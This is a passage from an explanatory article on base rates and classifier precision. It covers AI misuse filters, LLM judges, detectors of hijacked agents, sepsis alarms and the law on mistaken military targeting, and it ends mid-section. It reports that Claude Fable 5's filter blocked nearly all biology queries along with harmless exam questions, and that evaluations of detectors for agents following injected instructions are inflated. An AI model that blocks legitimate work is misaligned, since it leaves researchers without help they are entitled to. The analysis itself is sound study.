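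1. While Claude writes an answer, a probe, which is a very small statistical model, reads the numbers inside Claude's network and scores the exchange. This costs almost nothing, so the probe can check all traffic.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model reads the request together with the answer. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is high enough.

The team ran this system on a month of live traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 queries it received. A false positive in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user. The first stage also raises the base rate of harmful queries in the second. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the probe sends on nearly all of those, about one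 in 550 queries that reach the second stage is harmful.

A flagged request is not always refused. Flagged requests to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, go to a less capable Claude model. Other filters only mark conversations for staff to review.

### The same filter at three base rates

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a tester has to read about a million randomly drawn requests to find 100 harmful ones. Testers therefore write or collect harmful examples and often add a similar number of harmless ones. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in the field, where harmful requests are much rarer.

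The table follows a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate through a million requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

These error rates are realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Anthropic system that blocked 95% of a set of artificial attacks and raised refusals in live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For half the flags to be right at the lowest base rate in the table, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

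### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for its weapons filters, and they have different denominators.

| Figure | Filter | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| 44% refused | 2025 prototype, which favored catching attacks | Claude.ai traffic |
| 1.74% wrongly refused | Improved version of the prototype | Claude.ai traffic |
| 0.38 points more refusals than without a filter | 2025 filter for chemical weapons only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
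| 0.073% refused | Older design, as reported in 2026 | Live queries |
| 0.05% refused | New two-stage design | Live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The 0.38 points correspond to 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.38 points with the new rate of 0.05% and reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the old figure counts additional refusals per conversation by a filter for chemical weapons, while the new one counts all refusals per query by a filter with a wider scope. The last two rows both count refusals of live queries, and the drop between them is 32%.

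Cunningham and colleagues also define the 0.05% as a share of all queries, not of harmless ones. The two denominators are almost the same size, but some of the refusals may be correct. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, 19% of its refusals are correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the share falls to 1.9%. The refusal rate is 0.05% in both cases, so it can't be used to work out what share of refusals is correct.

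An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few users. The team found that its probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than its other classifiers did. If 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology and all the refusals fall on them, the overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses 5% of queries on those subjects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, uses narrower denominators for its cybersecurity filter. The filter's sensitivity was 100% on the company's own set of harmful examples. To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. These are the harmless sessions that look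 most like attacks, so the block rate among them should be much higher than the rate for all harmless traffic.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also uses an AI model's opinion as the reference standard. Its method asks Claude, after each answer, whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the stronger classifier flags one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure), only about 7% of Claude's flags would match one of its flags. The team says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier was among those methods, the test may have counted some real misuse as false positives.

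### Study, defense or misuse

A question about growing a dangerous virus can come from a student, a vaccine developer or someone planning an attack, and all three may use the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of harmless work that looks dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Malicious users can also present their work as ordinary research.

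Security questions are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic sorts them into four tiers: prohibited use, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as testing a network by breaking into it; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign use, such as fixing a known flaw. Anthropic says the difference between a legitimate request and a harmful one in the high-risk tier is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A request may contain neither fact, so Fable 5 blocks the whole tier.

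Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The share of blocks that are correct therefore depends on the label, as it did with the drug-detection dogs. Suppose that of 1,000 blocked requests, 10 come from people who intend harm, 590 are dual-use requests from legitimate researchers, and 400 are harmless requests in the safety margin. Then 60% of the blocks are correct if the label is "a request the policy is meant to block because of its content", but 1% are if the label is "a request from somebody who intends harm". A better language model can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, but it can't separate the 10 requests from people who intend harm from the 590 from researchers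 if the wording is the same.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, which frustrated biologists and made the model hard to test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. According to the article, the safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. Exam questions are clearly for study, so a filter that blocks them has a high false positive rate on such questions under almost any definition of misuse.

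Anthropic replied that it had known the filter would frustrate legitimate users but chose it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. That reduction doesn't show what share of biology questions the filter still stops. Anthropic says the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how many harmful requests it now misses.

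In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the original filter. He argues that users got the weaker model about 5% of the time, and that without the filter they would have had it all the time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable 5. He would still like the 5% to fall to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, at most about one in 500 of the requests sent to the weaker model would be malicious. His argument works well for people who rarely ask about biology, but biologists got the weaker model for nearly all their professional questions and so gained little from the release.

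Anthropic's longer-term plan is to verify who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology filters. Verification adds evidence about intent that the text of a request lacks. If verified researchers are much less likely to intend harm than other users who ask the same question, a flag on one of them is much less likely to be right, and the company can justify a higher flagging threshold for that group.

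### Balanced accuracy

Companies also use classifiers to compare AI models, for instance on how often each gives a harmful answer. The classifier is then usually another AI model, called a judge, and the company has to choose among several. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing by the average of each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

If a model gives harmful answers at a true rate b, a judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f will flag a share

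flag rate = s × b + f × (1 − b)

If a judge has sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the difference between two models' flag rates is (s − f) times the difference between their true rates. A judge with a larger s − f therefore preserves more of the real difference. Balanced accuracy is (1 + s − f) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as s − f does. Unlike precision or ordinary accuracy, it doesn't change with the share of harmful answers in the test set.

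Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 8.3% are violations. The last column, calculated from their rates, shows what the precision would be if one answer in 10,000 were a violation.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 85% | 85% | 81% | 32% | 0.05% |
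| Judge B | 57% | 92% | 90% | 75% | 41% | 0.07% |

Judge B has higher ordinary accuracy because most examples are harmless and B seldom flags harmless examples. But if two models really differed by ten percentage points, the measured difference would be 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy.

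The simulations used models that broke the rules in 1% to 50% of answers. When violations are much rarer, random variation in false positives can matter more than how much of the difference between two models' violation rates a judge preserves. Judge A has a higher false positive rate than judge B, which makes its flag rate vary about 30% more from sample to sample, while the difference it measures between two models is only about 24% larger. B would then be slightly better at telling the models apart, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

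Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure the share of flags that are right. Collot and colleagues warn that a judge with a higher score can have lower precision. The filter with 95% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 97.25%, the same as a filter that catches 94.5% of harmful requests and never flags a harmless one. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, 1.9% of the first filter's flags are right, compared with all of the second's.

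### Precision at several base rates

A tester who doesn't know the base rate can report precision for a range of base rates. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) do this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* for a related kind of filter, which checks records of an AI agent's actions for signs that it has followed instructions an attacker planted in email or web pages. They found that in 11 published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

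The table gives results for two of the team's detectors. The first is a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, and the second is a neural network that processes the calls in order. The figures at 50% and 10%, and the neural network's figure at 0.1%, are calculated from the team's error rates.

| Share of sessions attacked | Precision, statistical model | Precision, neural network |
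|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The statistical model has an AUC of 0.879 (random guessing gives 0.5), but at a 2% attack rate it raises about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. The statistical model flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. A company that tests on easy harmless examples can therefore overestimate precision even if it uses the right base rate.

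Even a table like this assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same on new data. The team trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where none did better than chance. A detector given the full text of each session had an AUC of 0.999 on the first benchmark and 0.520 on the second. It had apparently learned how the makers of the first benchmark generated their examples.

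### Estimating misuse from the flag rate

A company that knows how often its filter flags requests may want to work out how many are really harmful. Solving the flag-rate formula for b gives

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a filter flags 4% of requests and catches 80% of harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 3%, the estimated base rate is 1% / 77%, or 1.3%. If its false positive rate is 3.5%, the estimate is 0.5% / 76.5%, or 0.65%. Raising the false positive rate by half a percentage point therefore halves the estimated base rate, and it also halves the filter's estimated precision, from 26% to 13%. At a false positive rate of 4% the estimated base rate is zero, and above that it is negative.

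An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less than an error in the false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%. The false positive rate matters more because most flags are false positives, and the estimate depends on the small number left after subtracting them. To measure a false positive rate of 3% to within 0.25 percentage points, a tester needs about 18,000 requests that are known to be harmless and resemble the harmless requests in live traffic.

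The problem is worse for Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate. If the filter catches 95% of harmful queries, their base rate could be anywhere from zero (if every refusal was a mistake) to one in 1,900 (if none was).

Reading a random sample of the flagged requests gives a better estimate of the base rate. If staff read 500 of them and judge 100 to be harmful, precision is about 20%. If the filter flags 4% of requests and has a sensitivity of 80%, the base rate is 4% × 20% / 80% = 1%, with a range of about 0.8% to 1.2% from sampling error. This method doesn't require the false positive rate, but it still requires the sensitivity, and the staff have to agree on what counts as harmful.

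### The cost of a miss

In February 2026, an attacker carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, Canada. The province has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The suit alleges that OpenAI's safety systems flagged the attacker's account months before the shooting and that the company did not alert police (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*). *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) also mentions an earlier account ban. Other lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to tell the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies those claims. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized publicly (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

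If the province is right, the filter worked and the mistake came when staff decided what to do about the flag. A test of the filter alone would count this account as a success. The sensitivity of the whole process is the share of dangerous users whom the filter flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged whom staff then report.

Reporting every flagged user would include any future attackers among them, but nearly all the reports would concern people who will never attack anyone. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000 accounts, one report in 2,000 concerns a future attacker. If reviewers instead pick out the 200 most worrying accounts, including three of the five, the rate rises to about one in 67, but the company fails to report the other two attackers.

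Which policy is better depends on how bad each error is. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police inquiries, and a report prevents an attack half the time, reporting a user is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about one in 500. On those assumptions, the company should report the 200 accounts but not the other 9,800, of which about one in 4,900 belongs to a future attacker. If a missed attack is instead as bad as 10,000 needless inquiries, the company should report all the accounts.

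## Hospital sepsis alarms: one model, several definitions of the disease

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to detect it earlier. The model comes from Epic Systems, which also makes software for patient records. Every 15 or 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

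Hospitals keep detailed records on every patient, including those the model didn't flag, so evaluators can look for missed cases more easily than a welfare office can. But no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Evaluators have to infer it from bills, treatment orders or measurements, and which patients they count as having sepsis depends on which of these they use.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

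Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. About 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* took the 0.63 to mean that the model identifies 63% of patients at risk, almost twice its actual sensitivity.

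Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how sepsis was labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of American health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

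Epic replied that the team had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would have missed more. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic also cited a Colorado study that found Epic's model more accurate than the warning score doctors there already used. That comparison is relevant because a mediocre model can still improve on what a hospital has.

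Epic's best point was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped them. But staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to reach them, or about 38 for each patient.

### Alerts after treatment has begun

An alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the original model's accuracy came from scores produced after that point, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognized the problem.

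| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so an alert barely changes the probability that the patient will develop sepsis. These figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 20% in every row. Nearly all the apparent improvement comes from detecting more true cases after doctors had started to act.

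The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor's order could raise the score meant to warn the doctor. This problem, called label leakage, probably doesn't explain the whole drop in AUC, because the model also had less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

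The second row also overstates the model's value as an early warning, even though it excludes every score after the patient met the criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had already ordered a test or treatment by then.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It learns from the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

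| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians recognized the sepsis, so its scores add to what doctors already know. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original.

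These results leave out patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic says scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The alerts may also have influenced the labels. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to hospital records, a patient counts as a case only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so a doubtful alert can end up counted as correct. If staff overlook a patient with sepsis, a correct alert counts as false. Sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that the alerts added few cases, though the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

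The result also depends on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, where staff couldn't see the scores. Counting each patient once, by their highest relevant score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. When the team checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and precision about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

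Counting patients overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms that occur long before onset in patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, so the model has fewer chances to flag them wrongly. But counting hourly predictions can overstate the burden of alerts, since a nurse may need to assess a patient only once after several alerts. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for this reason. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

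### Three definitions for the same patients

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, common in research, requires suspected infection and failing organs. SEP-1, which the government uses for hospital quality reporting, requires failing organs and at least two signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health statistics, requires a culture, antibiotics and failing organs.

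| Definition | Cases | Base rate | AUC | Average precision over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 24% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 16% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 11% |

A company could truthfully advertise either the AUC under SEP-1 or the precision under Sepsis-3. The base rate explains only some of the differences between rows, because the AUC also varies, and it compares cases with non-cases regardless of how many there are of each.

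At a threshold of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 visits, and 11.4% of those flags were correct under Sepsis-3. At most 5.6% of the same flags could be correct under SEP-1, even if they included every SEP-1 case.

Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis begins, so studies that use it can still label cases differently. Onset could be when organs start to fail, when a doctor first suspects infection, or whichever comes first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three kinds of model on intensive-care records under each reading. The number of cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the reading. Changing the reading moved a model's AUC by up to 6 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for changing the model. The worst model under the easiest reading had a higher AUC (0.844) than the best model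 under the hardest (0.829).

Most of the differences between readings came from which patients remained in the study. The team excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, so a reading that places onset earlier excludes more patients. When the team applied the strictest exclusions to all three readings, the differences shrank. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes that a broader definition can also add milder cases that are harder to tell from other intensive-care patients.

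### Adjusting a score to a new base rate

If the definition stays the same and only the base rate changes, a hospital can correct a patient's score without retraining the model. The score first has to be calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 60% risk, 60% turn out to have sepsis. Epic's scores aren't probabilities. When Dutta and colleagues treated them as if they were, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points under Sepsis-3, more than the base rate. Before correcting Epic's scores, a hospital would have to look up how often patients with a given score had sepsis.

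Let b₀ be the base rate where the score was calibrated and b₁ the base rate in the new hospital. The correction is

new odds = old odds × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

Suppose a model calibrated where 20% of patients have sepsis assigns a 60% risk to a patient at a new hospital, where the base rate is 5%.

1. A risk of 60% means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
2. The odds before seeing the score were 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 in the old hospital and are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 in the new one. Their ratio is 0.21.
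3. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.316, which is a risk of 0.316 / 1.316 = 24%.

This works because the patient's symptoms multiplied the odds of sepsis by six in the old hospital, from 0.25 to 1.5, and under the label shift assumption they should do the same in the new one. The new hospital also has to know its own base rate, which is hard to work out from the number of flags, as it is for filters on requests to AI models.

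The results from the four health systems suggest that label shift is a poor assumption for sepsis. Michigan's error rates and MetroHealth's base rate imply a precision of 6%, but MetroHealth's actual precision was 20%. Part of the difference may come from retraining the model at each site. But the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is probably harder to recognize in patients who are already very ill.

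The correction can make a good score worse. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnosing a disease that already causes the symptoms from forecasting an event that depends on the patient's present condition. If the new hospital has less sepsis only because its patients are younger, and the model already accounts for age, a patient with the same record may have the same 60% risk at both hospitals. Lowering the score to 24% would count the patients' youth twice. An early warning for sepsis is partly a diagnosis and partly a forecast, so a hospital should check the corrected scores against its own cases.

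The formula also fails if the definition changes. Suppose the patients are identical in both hospitals, but the second uses a stricter definition that keeps a quarter of the first hospital's cases. The base rate again falls from 20% to 5%, and the formula again gives 24%. If the stricter definition keeps a quarter of the cases at every score, the right answer is 60% × 1/4 = 15%. If it keeps two thirds of the cases among patients as ill as this one, it is 40%. The hospital can find out which figure is closer only by relabeling a sample of patients under the new definition.

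### When an alert is worth sending

A probability doesn't tell a hospital whom to flag. That also depends on the harm of each error. Let p be the patient's probability of sepsis, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. The patient with a corrected risk of 24% is still above it. A patient whose risk was 30% before the correction falls to about 8%, below the threshold, so an alert is no longer worthwhile.

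A false alarm does little harm if it goes to a team whose job is to check on patients, but more if it interrupts a doctor treating somebody else. Epic made a similar point in its reply to the Michigan study, saying that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Net benefit uses the same costs to judge a whole set of alerts. It counts the true positives, subtracts the false positives weighted by F / M, and divides by the number of patients N:

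net benefit = (TP − FP × F / M) / N

Never sending an alert has a net benefit of zero. The table applies the formula to the 2021 Michigan results, with a miss counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| What counts as a useful alert | Useful | Needless | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has sepsis | 843 | 6,128 | +4.2 |
| The patient has sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics | 183 | 6,788 | −14.9 |

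The model is slightly better than no alerts under the first label, but under the second it does harm unless a miss is more than 37 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting might be reasonable for a disease that kills so many people, but a hospital should decide on it openly when choosing the threshold. The second label may be too strict, since an alert can also reassure a doctor who is unsure whether to continue treatment.

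The first net benefit also depends on the base rate. With the same error rates and costs, it would be +5.5 per 1,000 stays if 7% of patients had sepsis, zero if about 5.4% did, and −12 if 2% did.

A hospital that doesn't know its future base rate can average a model's performance over a range of plausible rates. Flores and colleagues propose fixing the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and averaging a variant of net benefit between them. They weight the range uniformly in log odds, so for a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000.

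They prefer this to accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally and assumes one base rate, and to AUC, which does not measure calibration. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who read the halved scores as probabilities would underestimate every risk. In their example, which predicted deaths in intensive care, the model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients but was badly calibrated for African American patients. The sample was too small to draw conclusions about the model in general. The method also assumes label shift.

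### Separate labels for correcting and judging

A hospital that uses its own patients' outcomes to correct a model needs to test the corrected model on different patients. One common correction shifts all the scores until their average equals the observed base rate. The average will then always match for the patients used to calculate the shift, whether or not it matches for others.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to a system that clears lung cancer patients at low risk of dying within two years and sends the rest to a doctor. They repeatedly split 123 patients, 28 of whom died, at random into three groups: 31 to correct the scores, 31 to set the thresholds and 61 to judge the decisions.

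Before the correction, the system sent every patient to a doctor. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, but it cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual summary measure, the share of all patients whose actual outcome was among those the system listed as possible, barely moved, from 91.7% to 91.0%. It mostly reflects the survivors, who made up 77% of the group. The correction changed almost nothing with a second model, which was based on scans.

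Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share wrongly cleared to 1.7%, but then 95.6% of all patients needed a doctor's review. The team's data included too few deaths to do better. At the 90% level the team used, setting such a threshold requires a group with at least nine deaths, and a group of 31 patients contained about seven on average. In a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of about 300 patients would contain nine cases on average, and the hospital would need more patients to correct the scores and judge the result.

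## What the law means by a reasonable mistake

When a soldier or police officer acts on a wrong classification, the law determines whether the error was excusable, whereas a hospital can choose how many false alarms to accept for each case of sepsis it catches. The law of war and the American law on searches both excuse some mistakes that a careful person could have made. Most of their rules predate machine learning, and courts have rarely applied them to errors that began in software.

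### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on protecting civilians from attack. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 creates a similar presumption for schools and houses. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept that they must take feasible precautions before attacking.

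The treaty doesn't say how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, an army could never attack someone on the basis of a flag from a classifier whose flags are right 90% of the time. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information.

The 2015 edition of the American military's *Law of War Manual* stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", as quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point. It also warned that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, according to another Lieber Institute post by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts. The 2023 edition reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information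 indicates otherwise.

In the same Lieber Institute series, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, asks how much information is enough to rebut the presumption. He argues that telling a jury that a defendant is presumed innocent means little unless the jury also learns what the prosecution has to prove. The manual requires an honest belief and rules out "mere speculation", but rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Corn finds it unclear whether a commander breaks the law by acting on an honest belief that no reasonable commander would have held.

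Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty and argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. By the same rule as for a hospital alert, attacking is worthwhile only if the probability that the target is lawful exceeds C / (A + C), where A is the military value of attacking a real target and C is the harm of attacking a civilian by mistake. If C is nine times A, the threshold is 90%. For a target three times as valuable, it is 9 / (3 + 9), or 75%. A commander can't calculate a threshold this way because the law gives no values for A and C, but the formula does imply that attacking junior fighters requires more certainty than attacking senior ones. The officers who described Lavender, however, reported far less checking of junior targets.

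### What a commander knew or should have known

The rule against judging commanders in hindsight comes from the Hostage Case, a trial of German generals that ended at Nuremberg in 1948. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his army to destroy the towns, roads and ports of Finnmark in northern Norway as it retreated in 1944. He expected Soviet troops to follow in strength, but they didn't. The tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may have been unnecessary, but it acquitted him on this charge because it had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

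Rendulic had good reasons for his mistake. Soviet troops had land routes open to them and ships available for landings behind his lines, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. So the case offers little help to a commander who could easily have learned more. It also concerned a crime against property, whereas compensation can't undo a mistaken attack on a person.

The same judgment limits what a commander can claim not to have known. Other defendants said they were unaware of crimes described in reports to their headquarters. The tribunal held that a commander "cannot ignore obvious facts and plead ignorance as a defence". By that reasoning, an army that has measured its classifier's error rate can't easily defend a commander by saying the result never reached him. It is harder to say what a commander should have known when an analyst has recorded the decisive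 fact in a tool that isn't linked to the target database, as happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

Later courts turned these ideas into the test of the reasonable commander. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software for recommending targets may weaken the judgment this test relies on. A commander who receives a rapid stream of numerical recommendations may come to rely on them too much, yet people tend to treat the software's errors as harmless because they assume a human will catch them. An army therefore can't defend a weak classifier by pointing to human review unless it shows that the reviewers catch its mistakes.

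### Honest and reasonable mistakes of fact

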